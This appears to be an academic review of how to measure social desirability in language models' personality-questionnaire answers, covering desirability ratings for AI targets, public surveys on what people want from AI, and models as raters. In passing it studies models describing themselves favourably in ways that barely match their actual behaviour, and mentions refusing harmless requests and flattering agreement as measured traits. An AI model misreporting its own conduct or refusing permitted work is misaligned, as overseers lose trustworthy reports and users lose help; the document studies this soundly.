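An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. The coefficients are in standard deviations. If two items have the same ratings on the other five properties and one is a standard deviation more desirable, its link to the component is on average .406 standard deviations lower. The 95 per cent intervals exclude zero only for desirability (−.653 to −.159) and inner-life content (.054 to .413). Pleasantness correlates clearly with the link when considered alone, but it adds almost nothing once desirability is in the model, because desirable items also tend to be pleasant. Together the six ratings explain 22.1 per cent of the variation between items.

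Models low on the component therefore tend to agree with desirable items and disagree with items about inner experience, and models high on it do the reverse. The direction of one questionnaire's answer scale may have blurred this result. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a motivation questionnaire whose standard answers run from 1 (very true) to 4 (very false). If the study kept that order, a negative correlation on those items means models high on the component agreed *more*, for example with "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". That would fit the researchers' interpretation better than the reported signs do.

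Raters had to assume that "the respondent" sincerely agreed with the item and judge how favourably this would portray the respondent "under ordinary social norms". Their instructions never mention an AI respondent, and raters who apply ordinary social norms almost certainly picture a person. So the study used human desirability values to explain machines' answers.

This leaves open the possibility that the two coefficients reflect a single cause. Suppose that claiming an inner life counts against an AI. An item's value for an AI would then be its human value minus a deduction for inner-life content. With *D* for rated desirability and *P* for inner-life content, both in standard deviations, the relevant part of the regression is

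−.406*D* + .233*P* = −.406(*D* − 0.57*P*).

A single AI-specific value equal to *D* − 0.57*P* could thus replace both ratings. Plisiecki and colleagues similarly hypothesize that developers may train models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human, but they add that the large differences between models from the same company are evidence against deliberate training of this kind. The hypothesis doesn't follow from the algebra, because a model that denies having feelings may be answering accurately. A direct test would be to have the same 300 items rated for an AI assistant and see whether inner-life content still predicts anything once the regression includes these new values.

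The three raters agreed hardly better than chance on dependence on the human world, the property that comes closest to measuring which items lose their meaning for a machine. The broad definition may be part of the reason. It counted friendship, employment, religion and personal biography as human circumstances, and the raters seldom used the lowest point of the scale. A narrower question, such as whether the statement could be true or false of an AI assistant, might work better. Until someone tries it, any division of items into applicable and inapplicable, including Malberg and colleagues' split of 16 and 17, reflects the judgment of whoever made it.

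### Items written for models

Researchers can avoid questions about human activities, such as parties and haircuts, by writing new items for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviours in which language models are known to differ, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing with users too readily. Of these, 240 are statements that the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 60 describe a situation with four possible responses. Contreras gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers.

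The statements had to follow six rules. They describe what the respondent tends to do instead of what it feels, and they avoid human-sounding words such as "enjoy", the words "always" and "never", and comparisons with other models. The other two rules concern how desirable an answer looks. Contreras avoided self-deprecating statements because a model will simply disagree that it does something "unnecessarily". He instead used wording such as "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable". Where possible, he also softened the statements, for example by writing "may not" instead of "probably don't", to reduce the pressure to give the desirable answer.

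A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept 100 of the statements to measure them. The same factors appeared in both halves of the repeated runs, and none had a clear counterpart in the Big Five.

To find out whether the self-descriptions matched behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary user requests, 100 from each model. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers on the five factors, and three language models acted as judges and rated all of them. The correlations below are across the 25 models:

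| Factor | A high scorer claims to | Range of self-description scores | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapt, structure and engage | 1.49–3.79 | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | stay in scope and withhold judgment | 1.01–1.98 | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | be cautious and refuse ambiguous requests | 2.77–4.67 | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
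| Boldness | be original, confident and opinionated | 2.12–4.44 | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | add disclaimers, preambles and offers | 1.81–4.35 | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves barely correlated with people's ratings (average r = .09, 95 per cent interval −.07 to .18). The human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of between .55 and .78, so their unreliability can't explain the low average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, but with only 25 models its interval also includes zero.

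On responsiveness, self-descriptions followed the model judges' ratings (.53) much more closely than the human raters' (.18). The difference is statistically significant (*p* = .04) before correcting for the number of comparisons, and Contreras treats it as suggestive. It remained when he controlled for the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the answers. Perhaps the models describing themselves and the models judging have a similar idea of what a good assistant is like, which people don't entirely share.

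Ratings of how good or bad each statement would make an AI look would help to test that explanation, but Contreras reports none. The statements went through a systematic review for redundancy and breaches of the rules, and leading models commented informally on the content.

The answers on deference show why careful wording isn't enough. The statements followed the rules, yet every model scored below 2, the point labelled "disagree". The models may not be deferential, or the statements may still look bad despite their soft wording. The answers alone can't settle this, because a respondent may reject a statement for being unflattering or for being false, so uniform disagreement is a poor guide to which statements are self-deprecating. Edwards avoided this circularity by getting his desirability ratings from a separate group. If raters put the 26 deference statements at around 2 on a nine-point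 scale of desirability, we would expect any respondent that wanted to look good to reject them. If raters put them near 5, the uniform rejection would need another explanation.

Wording rules also don't change the content of an item. Two of the verbosity statements are "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" and "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question". Both are mild and describe behaviour, but the first is arguably a fault, while the second is clearly a good quality and agreeing with it counts against verbosity. A respondent that always chose the better-looking answer would score as concise, however long its replies were. Only rating the desirability of each statement would show how closely desirability is tied to the trait.

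Desirability doesn't fully explain these data. Responsiveness draws on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour that Contreras started from, and he describes it as a broad "good assistant" factor. Such a factor might emerge if the models were mostly claiming to be good, but their scores range from 1.49 to 3.79, so some models did not make that claim. They may differ in how strongly they favour desirable answers, or in what they treat as desirable for an AI.

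Dregger and colleagues instead had people describe chatbots. Their Artificial Personality Questionnaire started from a seven-dimension model. Extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness come from the Big Five, humour and honesty from an extension of it, and artificiality and serviceability from earlier work on conversational agents. In three experiments with 395 participants in all, agreeableness and conscientiousness partly carried over from people, but extraversion did not emerge as a separate dimension. A standard Big Five questionnaire, the BFI-2, had poor reliability in the third experiment, and its factors made no sense.

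These ratings describe a particular chatbot rather than what would be desirable in one, but they suggest where desirability may have changed. Dregger and colleagues warn that too much assertiveness may harm an interaction, which fits the guess that "I take charge" looks worse in an assistant than in a person. They also define trust partly as whether the system appears harmless, whereas for a person trust means believing in other people's good intentions. A rater who sees the word "trusting" may have either quality in mind.

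### Whether AI needs tests of its own

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that replacing an occasional item about parties would not go nearly far enough. They compare a personality test for a language model to a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero doesn't mean that the robot has died.

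Psychologists select and score test items using answers from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the relation between an item and a trait may not hold outside that population. The trait itself may also not carry over, because the Big Five traits summarise differences between people, who have bodies and social lives. Anxiety and trust may be meaningless for language models, and some qualities that matter in models may not apply to people.

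The first problem has a standard mathematical form. Let *X*ᵢ be the answer to item *i* and *ξ* the respondent's level of the trait. A simple measurement model is

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ,

where *α*ᵢ is the item's baseline, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait and *ε*ᵢ is random error. A test has *measurement invariance* if respondents with the same *ξ* have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Otherwise the same score can mean different things in different groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that models' answers do not vary together in the way that human answers do.

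A change in desirability is enough to break invariance even if the trait carries over perfectly. Suppose that respondents also shift each answer by *γd*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is the item's desirability for their own kind and *γ* is how strongly they follow it. If a person and an AI have the same trait level, their answers will then differ by *γ* times the gap between the item's two desirability values. For "I take charge", with the invented desirability values of 6.8 for a person and 3.2 for an AI, and an invented *γ* of 0.2, the AI's answer would be 0.72 points lower on a five-point scale than that of an equally assertive person.

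Defenders of human questionnaires can reply that the answers are informative even if they don't measure human traits. Shao and colleagues don't claim that models have personalities, but they found that a model's profile was highly reproducible across repeated runs, and that they could identify the model from its answers and its gaps. Plisiecki and colleagues likewise used human items to find a tendency that the items were never meant to measure. Sühr and colleagues object to reading scores as human traits, and their objection has much less force against this more modest use.

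New tests don't guarantee better measurement. In *Personality Without Persons?*, 244 models answered the questionnaire best suited to language models, and differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. The five human factors did not reappear, even though the items suited the models. Contreras's items were about models from the start, but they still gave little information about behaviour. Dregger and colleagues add that factors derived from models' answers may be familiar traits under new names. Sühr and colleagues could fairly answer that they asked for validated tests, not just new items. But validation needs a defined population, and they admit that nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be, since thousands of models descend from a few originals.

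Even when human items are used modestly, a researcher who calls an answer socially desirable has to specify whether it is desirable for a person or for a machine. If a model denies that it feels others' emotions, the answer is unflattering by the desirability ratings made for people, but raters who dislike machines that claim to have feelings would rate it as the most flattering answer available.

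## Asking people what is desirable in an AI

To collect desirability values for an AI, a researcher can take the usual instruction for human targets, replace "an adult person" with "an AI assistant" and have a few hundred people rate the items. But raters can understand the new instruction in two ways. Some will rate how desirable it is for an AI to have the trait, and others will rate how good it looks for an AI to describe itself that way. When the target is a person, the two ratings are mostly similar, because friendliness is a good quality and "I am friendly" is a respectable thing to say. There are exceptions, such as announcing one's own modesty. When the target is an AI, the two ratings can be opposite even for very ordinary items.

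### Having a trait and claiming it

"I sometimes make mistakes" is the clearest example of an item whose rating depends on whether the rater considers the trait or the statement. A rater who thinks about the trait will put the item near the bottom of the scale, because making mistakes is a fault. A rater who thinks about the statement may put it near the top, because most people know that AI assistants make mistakes, and one that admits it sounds honest. "I never make mistakes" has the reverse pattern, since never making mistakes would be excellent but an assistant's claim to that effect would be hard to believe.

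"I have feelings" is more difficult because raters disagree about whether it is true. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a representative survey in which one in five US adults believed in 2023 that some AI systems were already sentient. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience at that time. The median answer was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among researchers. Raters who are sure the claim is false will think an assistant that makes it is lying or malfunctioning, while those who believe it may think the assistant is being candid.

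A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a rater would give the statement a rating of *T* if it were true and *F* if it were false, and thinks it is true with probability *p*. If the rater averages over the two possibilities, the rating is

*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*.

With invented values of 6 for *T* and 2 for *F*, a rater who puts the probability at 5 per cent rates the statement 2.2, and one who puts it at 90 per cent rates it 5.6. The two have the same standards for AI and disagree only about a fact, but a table of desirability values would show a 3.4-point difference.

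Worries about safety can lower the rating too. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 per cent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14 per cent disagreed. Raters who share this worry may call feelings undesirable in an AI even if they would find the assistant pleasant to talk to.

The same survey also shows why truth and desirability need separate questions. The public and the researchers both thought it unlikely that AI already had subjective experience, but they differed widely on whether anyone should create it. Of the public, 41 per cent agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems and 31 per cent disagreed. Among the researchers, 17 per cent agreed and 59 per cent disagreed. (Disagreeing with "never" doesn't mean wanting an AI with feelings, so these figures are not desirability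 ratings either.)

The question about claiming is better suited to building or interpreting a questionnaire, because a questionnaire records what respondents say about themselves. Research on job applicants supports this. In *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*, Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024) had raters imagine applying for a leadership position and pick the most desirable of seven levels of agreement with each item. The raters therefore judged answers, as Kuncel and Tellegen had proposed, and for a stated setting. The answer expressing the most of the trait came out as best for only 38 of the 125 items. That proportion would be higher in an ordinary questionnaire, because the researchers had reworded 65 of the items to produce other patterns.

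Another 1,070 people then answered the items twice, once honestly and once as applicants for such a job. When people answered as applicants, scores rose by an average of 0.74 points on the seven-point scale for items where the answer expressing the most of a trait looked best, and fell by 0.58 for items where the answer expressing the least looked best. Across all the items, the pattern of desirability correlated at .84 with the size and direction of the shift. Ratings of how an answer looks can predict quite well what people do when they have a reason to look good. Whether they would predict a language model's answers equally well is unknown.

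### A rating procedure for an AI

The safest approach is to ask about truth, having the trait and claiming it separately. This table shows what the results might look like for the two example items, with invented numbers:

| What the rater judges | Scale | "I have feelings" | "I sometimes make mistakes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the statement apply to this assistant? | Yes or no | 35% say no | 1% say no |
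| How likely is it to be true? | 0 to 100% | 14% | 96% |
| Suppose the assistant really is like this. How desirable is that? | 1 to 9 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Suppose the assistant says this about itself. How good does it look? | 1 to 9 | 2.9 | 7.1 |

Raters answer the third question as if the statement were true, which should keep their doubts about AI feelings out of the rating. The fourth question leaves those doubts in on purpose, because a claim that sounds false makes the speaker look worse, and a respondent that wanted to look good would have to take this into account. A researcher can then use the truth ratings to check how much of a low desirability rating comes from disbelief.

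Raters need a description of the AI they are judging, because "an AI assistant" could mean anything from a homework helper to a companion app, and people want different things from each. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used eight sliders to set a chatbot's personality while they discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and the leadership of a difficult team. They wanted the chatbot to be engaging, decent and willing to serve in all three conversations, but their other preferences varied with the task. A usable description might be "a general-purpose AI assistant that adults use by typing, mainly for questions, writing and programming". It should also say who the assistant is talking to, since a remark that reassures a new user may annoy a programmer. It should not say whether the assistant has feelings, because that would answer one of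 the items.

Research on trust in robots offers a precedent for a "does not apply" option. *Can you trust your trust measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) added "not applicable to this robot" and "not applicable to robots in general" to standard trust questionnaires. Participants used these options, particularly for questions about social aspects of trust, and what they considered inapplicable to robots in general depended on the context. Average scores did not differ significantly between questionnaires with and without the options, so adding them seems to do little harm.

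The "does not apply" option changes who contributes to an average. If raters who think an AI can't have feelings skip rating how desirable feelings would be, the remaining raters are mostly those who find the idea plausible. The share of raters who chose "does not apply" therefore has to appear next to the average. All raters should still rate how desirable it is for an AI to make the statement, because an AI can look bad for claiming something that cannot be true of it. An assistant that says "I get chores done right away" is making an odd claim whether or not the rater thinks chores apply to it.

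A separate group, drawn at random from the same pool of raters, should rate the same items for an adult person with the same wording. Otherwise a difference between new values for an AI and older values for people could come from the raters, the instruction or the year. It also seems wise to give the questions about having and claiming to different people, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. These separate groups require more raters, and the AI ratings may need more still if raters disagree more about an AI than about a person. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of raters, so an item with a standard deviation of 2.4 needs four times as many raters as an item with one of 1.2 for the same precision.

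The raters could be users, members of the general public, or developers. Users know what it is like to rely on an assistant. The general public includes people who are affected by AI but don't use it, and some of these people may have little idea what an assistant does. Developers have thought more about the systems and directly influence how models learn to behave.

Which group is best depends on what the values are for. If a researcher wants to know how readers will react to a model's self-description, users or the public are the obvious raters. If the aim is to detect whether a model is presenting itself favourably, the raters should share the model's learned standard of what is favourable, which may be closer to the developers' view. But not everyone with a technical job is a suitable rater. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reports interviews with creators of human-like AI about the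 desirable traits they build in to make their systems appear more human. They mentioned personalisation and natural language most often, and "ethical" and "compassionate" less often. A developer of a coding tool would probably have given quite different answers.

### What existing surveys come closest to

There appear to be no published norms for an AI target, so the nearest evidence comes from surveys of what AI should be like or how it should behave. These surveys are most informative about feelings.

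The UK AI Security Institute's *Should AI systems behave like people?* reports answers from 1,498 adults surveyed in March 2024, when the institute was called the AI Safety Institute. Sixty-one per cent opposed chatbots expressing joy or loneliness, and 19 per cent found it acceptable. But 52 per cent thought it was fine for a chatbot to say that it was "happy to help", and only 26 per cent saw a problem. The difference matters for questionnaire items because many are similarly ambiguous. Raters may take "I love to help others" as a polite phrase and "I feel others' emotions" as a claim to have an inner life.

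The institute gave each half of the sample a different version of every statement, one favourable to human-like AI and one sceptical, to counter people's tendency to agree with statements. That precaution would be worth copying. But the survey asked what is acceptable, and people can accept a remark without thinking it makes the chatbot look good. The middle of the seven-point scale also combined "neither agree nor disagree" with "don't know", so a researcher can't tell how many of the people who chose it had considered the question and were neutral. It was the most common answer to three of the four questions about mental states.

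Answers about *having* feelings vary enormously between countries. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine an ideal AI and to choose between two statements on each of nine subjects. For example, they chose between an AI that "does not have feelings and emotions" and one that has them. The table gives the percentage who chose the more active or human-like option:

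| The ideal AI | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24 | 44 | 82 |
| has autonomy | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| also needs care from people | 17 | 31 | 59 |
| keeps a personal connection with people | 21 | 36 | 66 |
| takes part in social situations | 20 | 35 | 66 |
| has a tangible form, such as a body | 28 | 34 | 66 |
| is spontaneous | 25 | 31 | 63 |
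| behaves differently in different situations | 33 | 40 | 89 |
| interacts on its own terms | 20 | 20 | 52 |

The Chinese participants were also younger on average than the European Americans (32 versus 40) and more often men, but it would be surprising if that explained a gap of 58 percentage points on feelings. These percentages still can't serve as desirability values, because someone who mildly prefers an AI with autonomy counts as much as someone who insists on it, and there was no neutral option. Each participant also had one of six kinds of AI in mind, including systems for monitoring wildlife and finding errors on an assembly line. The published percentages combine all six, even though wanting a wildlife monitor to have feelings is different from wanting a chatbot to have them.

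*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses 1,500 answers from English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, who told a language model in their own words, in a few sentences, how it should behave. Only 15 per cent of the answers mentioned human likeness. Of these, 57 per cent wanted it, 33 per cent rejected it and 10 per cent were mixed. One respondent accepted that AI has no feelings but thought that "a false compassion would go a long way". A single rating of "I have feelings" could not record this person's view that a display of feeling was desirable even though it was untrue.

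Truthfulness was by far the most common wish, which 49 per cent requested and nobody rejected. The percentages measure what came to mind, so they don't show that truthfulness has the highest desirability value. Nobody asked for a forgiving AI, for example, but people might still rate "I forgive others easily" as desirable for one. The coding was also uncertain, since two people who independently coded a tenth of the answers reached a weighted kappa of only .49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

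Many respondents specifically asked AI to admit when it is unsure, which suggests that people would rate the claim "I sometimes make mistakes" as desirable. People's choices between actual answers give this less support. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. Users slightly favoured answers with more confident statements (0.10, where 0 would mean no relation) and slightly disfavoured answers that acknowledged more limitations or uncertainty (−0.05). People may like humility more in principle than in practice. But users also favoured accuracy (0.11), so they may have preferred confident answers because those were correct more often. Admitting that one sometimes makes mistakes is also different from hedging a particular answer.

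The best comparison of different kinds of raters is *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about AI at work. Workers said which traits they wanted in an AI system that helped with their tasks, and developers said which traits they would design into one. Both groups rated twelve traits on five-point scales with a different quality at each end. Workers leaned towards straightforward systems and developers towards polite ones, with an average gap of 1.62 points across 16 economic sectors. Workers also leaned more than developers towards tolerant rather than strict systems, and practical rather than imaginative ones. The groups agreed much more closely on how warm a system should be, and showed no notable gap on how personalised it should be.

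These averages include only the sectors in which the groups differed significantly and by at least half a point, so they exaggerate the typical disagreement. They also come mainly from a language model that played workers and developers to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks. The contrast between straightforward and polite reappeared almost unchanged when Ranjit and colleagues used only the human ratings of 171 tasks, although some smaller contrasts did not. Most of the developers worked in software, data, IT infrastructure or machine learning, so few may have had any say in how a language model behaves.

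The two-ended scales are the main obstacle to using these results as desirability values. A worker who chooses the straightforward end may still think politeness is good, but less important. Building a desirability-matched questionnaire requires separate ratings of how good each quality looks before asking respondents to choose between them.

Guingrich and Pronin (2022) registered the closest design in *Personality & AI*. They planned to have people use a short Big Five questionnaire to describe real humans, the ideal human, God and the ideal AI. Comparing the ideal human with the ideal AI would show directly which traits people value differently in the two. No results appear to have been published.

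Even once its results are available, the study would give values for only a handful of broad descriptions. It would also measure how much of a trait the ideal AI has, which is not quite the same as how desirable the trait is. If raters placed the ideal AI in the middle of the extraversion scale, they might think moderate extraversion is best, or they might not care how extraverted an AI is.

### When an average hides disagreement

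Opposed views cancel out in some of the survey results. In Ge and colleagues' samples, large majorities of the Chinese participants wanted an ideal AI to have feelings and autonomy, while large majorities of the European Americans rejected these qualities. When the three samples are combined, 49 per cent favour feelings and 50 per cent favour autonomy, so both qualities look neutral.

The standard deviation helps to expose such cases, though it isn't enough by itself. Each of these invented sets of ratings has an average of 5:

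| Ratings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Everyone chooses 5 | 0 |
| Half choose 3 and half choose 7 | 2.0 |
| Equal numbers choose each point from 1 to 9 | 2.6 |
| Half choose 2 and half choose 8 | 3.0 |

Ratings split between two opposed groups at 3 and 7 have a smaller standard deviation than ratings spread evenly over the whole scale. To let readers tell these patterns apart, a researcher has to publish the distribution, as Seitz and colleagues did with histograms for some items, or at least the shares of raters who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale.

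Another option is to measure opposition. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* does this for free-text wishes by dividing the smaller of the positive and negative counts by the total number of mentions. The result ranges from 0, when all mentions are on one side, to 0.5, when they are evenly split. Human likeness scores .33 (76/229), while influencing users' opinions scores .04 (12/282) because nearly everyone who mentioned it was against it. The score doesn't reflect how many people mentioned a topic, so autonomy scores .25 from only four mentions, one for and three against.

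An item that divides raters is especially troublesome in a desirability-matched questionnaire. If half the raters give "I have feelings" a 2 and the other half an 8, a researcher who sees only the average may pair it with an item that everyone rates 5. The pair then looks matched, but every rater thinks one of the two statements is clearly more desirable.

How to handle an item that raters disagree about depends on why they disagree. If the raters who give "I have feelings" a low rating mostly think it is false, the truth ratings will show this, and the disagreement may shrink when raters suppose that the statement is true. If ratings differ by nationality, age or experience with chatbots, separate values for each group are more informative than one average. If raters simply want different things from an AI, no average describes what looks good to them, and the item is better left out of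 any questionnaire that needs a single value for it.

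## Asking models to rate items

A researcher could ask language models, instead of people, to rate how desirable each item is. Models can rate hundreds of items quickly, and their ratings are close to human ones when the target is a person. No published study appears to have had models rate questionnaire items for an AI, so the case for using them depends on how well they rate items about people and how much of that success would carry over to items about an AI.

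### Sixty ratings per statement

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Kensuke Okada, Yui Furukawa and Kyosuke Bunji needed desirability values to build their matched questionnaire. They got these values by having OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 100 short statements about the Big Five from the International Personality Item Pool.

For each repetition, the researchers shuffled the 100 statements, split them into four blocks of 25 and sent each block as a separate request with no conversation history. They described the statements to the model as "characteristics of people" and asked it to rate how desirable each one was "for an adult person", on the usual scale from 1 to 9. The model had to return 25 whole numbers and nothing else. Thirty repetitions gave 3,000 ratings per model, and each statement's desirability value was the average of its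 60 ratings across the two models.

"Make friends easily" scored 8.07, "Keep in the background" 4.70 and "Cut others to pieces" 1.00. Four statements in the final questionnaire, including "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", scored exactly 9.00, which is only possible if both models chose 9 every time. Human averages are less extreme. In the norms of Britz and colleagues, the most desirable of 500 adjectives averages about 8.6 when converted to the same scale. The models' ratings therefore can't rank the most desirable statements, even if people would see differences between them.

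To measure how well the repetitions agreed, Okada and colleagues used an intraclass correlation, which compares the variance between statements with the total variance of single ratings:

ICC = *σ*²ₛ / (*σ*²ₛ + *σ*²ᵣ + *σ*²ₑ).

Here *σ*²ₛ is the variance between statements, *σ*²ᵣ is the variance from some repetitions being more generous or harsher overall, and *σ*²ₑ is the remaining variance. The ICC was .980 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and .975 for GPT-5. The values of the 60 statements in the final questionnaire have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so with an ICC of .98, repeated ratings of a typical statement have a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points. The reliability of the 30-repetition average was above .999 for both models, but this isn't separate evidence, because it follows from these ICCs by the Spearman–Brown formula. The two models' averages correlated at .993.

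These figures compare the models only with themselves and each other. To compare them with people, the researchers drew 100 adjectives at random from the norms of Britz and colleagues and had each model rate them ten times. Both models' average ratings correlated at .950 with the human averages. This is a strong correlation, but the models' ratings still typically differed from the human ones by about 0.7 points on the nine-point scale. The researchers had no human ratings for the 100 statements, so the comparison covers only single adjectives.

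Rating how desirable the items are in a human suited the study, because the models that later answered the questionnaire were playing human characters with assigned personalities. It wouldn't suit a model answering as itself. Changing "an adult person" to "an AI assistant" in the instruction would not be quite enough, because the instruction would still introduce the statements as characteristics of people.

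### Where GPT-4o departed from human raters

Leistner, Hommel and colleagues (2025) provide a larger comparison with people in *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language*. They had 187 people describe themselves and others they liked or disliked, which produced 876 usable German words. Another 456 people each rated about 175 of the words on one of six properties, so every average comes from about 15 raters.

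Two models rated the desirability of words that people had also rated. One was a small model that Hommel had fine-tuned on human desirability ratings from 14 studies. Its ratings correlated at .92 with the human averages for the 369 words it had seen in training, but at only .65 for the 505 new ones. In Hommel's earlier work, the correlation for unseen items had been .80. The other model was GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, which received the same instructions as the human raters and rated each word 15 times. Its ratings correlated at .95 with the human averages.

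GPT-4o did much less well on the other five properties:

| Property | Reliability of human averages | Reliability of GPT-4o averages | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social desirability | .98 | 1.00 | .95 |
| Observability (how easy the trait is to see) | .78 | .98 | .67 |
| Base rate (how many people have it) | .73 | .99 | .66 |
| Stability (how lasting it is) | .79 | .99 | .59 |
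| Importance (how much it matters to know) | .75 | .99 | .58 |
| Abstractness (how many behaviours it covers) | .57 | .97 | .23 |

Human raters also agreed less about these properties, which limits how high the correlations could be. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation for abstractness only to .31. Yet GPT-4o was almost perfectly consistent on every property. Without human ratings, its reliability of .97 for abstractness would have looked as reassuring as its reliability for desirability.

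GPT-4o's desirability ratings were also more extreme than people's, with a standard deviation of 31.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 27.6. It sometimes interpreted words too literally. When asked to rate how stable the trait described by each word is, it rated "unstable" very low, whereas people presumably recognised that someone can be unstable for years. When it rated how common each trait is, its ratings correlated slightly more with people's ratings of desirability (.70) than with their ratings of commonness (.66). People's own ratings of desirability and commonness correlated at .46.

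The mixing of commonness and desirability could also affect ratings of AI. A model whose general approval of an item influences its other ratings could give similar answers when asked whether "I sometimes make mistakes" is true of an assistant, whether sometimes making mistakes is desirable, and whether admitting it looks good. Current models may separate these questions better than GPT-4o, which is now old, but a researcher would have to check this with items on which the answers should differ.

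### Repeated runs and additional models

Thirty ratings from one model are not equivalent to ratings from thirty people. Suppose that *μ*ⱼ is the value a large group of people would give item *j*. A model's rating on run *r* is then

*x*ⱼᵣ = *μ*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ⱼᵣ,

where *b*ⱼ is the model's lasting departure from people on that item and *e*ⱼᵣ varies from run to run. Averaging *R* runs leaves an error variance of

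*σ*²_b + *σ*²_e / *R*.

More runs reduce only the second term. Judging by the figures above, *σ*_b is roughly 0.7 points and *σ*_e roughly 0.4. With those values, the typical error is 0.81 points for one run and 0.70 for either thirty or a thousand runs.

A second model helps only if it departs from people on different items. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correlated at .950 with the human norms and at .993 with each other. If they agree as closely about adjectives as about statements, their departures from the human values correlate at

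(.993 − .950²) / (1 − .950²) = .93.

When the errors of *k* raters have an average correlation of *ρ*, the raters together are as precise as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent raters. With two models and a *ρ* of .93, this is 1.04. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because sampling error in the human averages is included in both models' errors and so inflates *ρ*. Even so, the second model seems to have added very little independent information about what people think.

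Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at .391 on average, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

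The 2.2 doesn't carry over directly to desirability ratings, because they differ from right-or-wrong judgments. A more serious problem is that the calculation requires human ratings for comparison, and there are none for an AI target. Without them, close agreement between models could mean either that they are all correct or that they share a mistake.

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) points out that human panels can have the same problem, since annotators who share a profession or institution may interpret a task alike. Three psychology students are therefore less informative than three people drawn at random from the public. But a researcher can recruit people from a defined population and estimate how much they differ, whereas it is unclear what population a handful of commercial models represents.

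Researchers can account for this dependence in several ways. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) distinguishes consistency across models, across prompts, and across repeated samples from one model and prompt. Okada and colleagues measured consistency across models and across repeated samples, but did not test whether a differently worded instruction would have produced the same values. Contreras split each model's 30 runs into two halves and weighted each run in a half by 1/15, so that the analysis counted 25 respondents rather than hundreds. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) includes a statistical model that allows repeated judgments to be correlated, but leaves extending it to ordinal ratings, such as a scale from 1 to 9, for future work.

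Repeated runs also don't show how much people disagree. On an item that divides the public, such as "I have feelings", a model might answer 5 on every run, and the tiny standard deviation would make the item look safely neutral. Having the model play different people doesn't reliably solve this. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave 31 models descriptions of 30 real survey respondents and drew 20 answers per description to a question about disliking change. The 20 answers for each description had an average standard deviation of only 0.21 points, but their averages correlated at just .05 with the real people's answers. The models relied mostly on one detail, how relevant the person said the changes were to them. For nearly all the models, the simulated people also differed less from one another than the real ones did.

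### From human targets to AI

Models probably rate human traits well because human writing is full of praise and blame for people. A model trained on millions of descriptions of kind neighbours and lazy colleagues can rate kindness as good and laziness as bad without a table of norms, though its training data may also have included such tables. Leistner and colleagues couldn't find out which words were in GPT-4o's training data and assumed that all of them were. The human ratings in their study were new, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have reproduced those averages from its training data, but ratings of many of the same words had existed for years.

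A model has less to draw on when the target is an AI, and what exists may conflict. Stories about robots, advertisements for assistants, complaints about chatbots and developers' rules for their models give different accounts of what an AI should be like. Ordinary people also disagree, as their answers about human likeness in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* showed.

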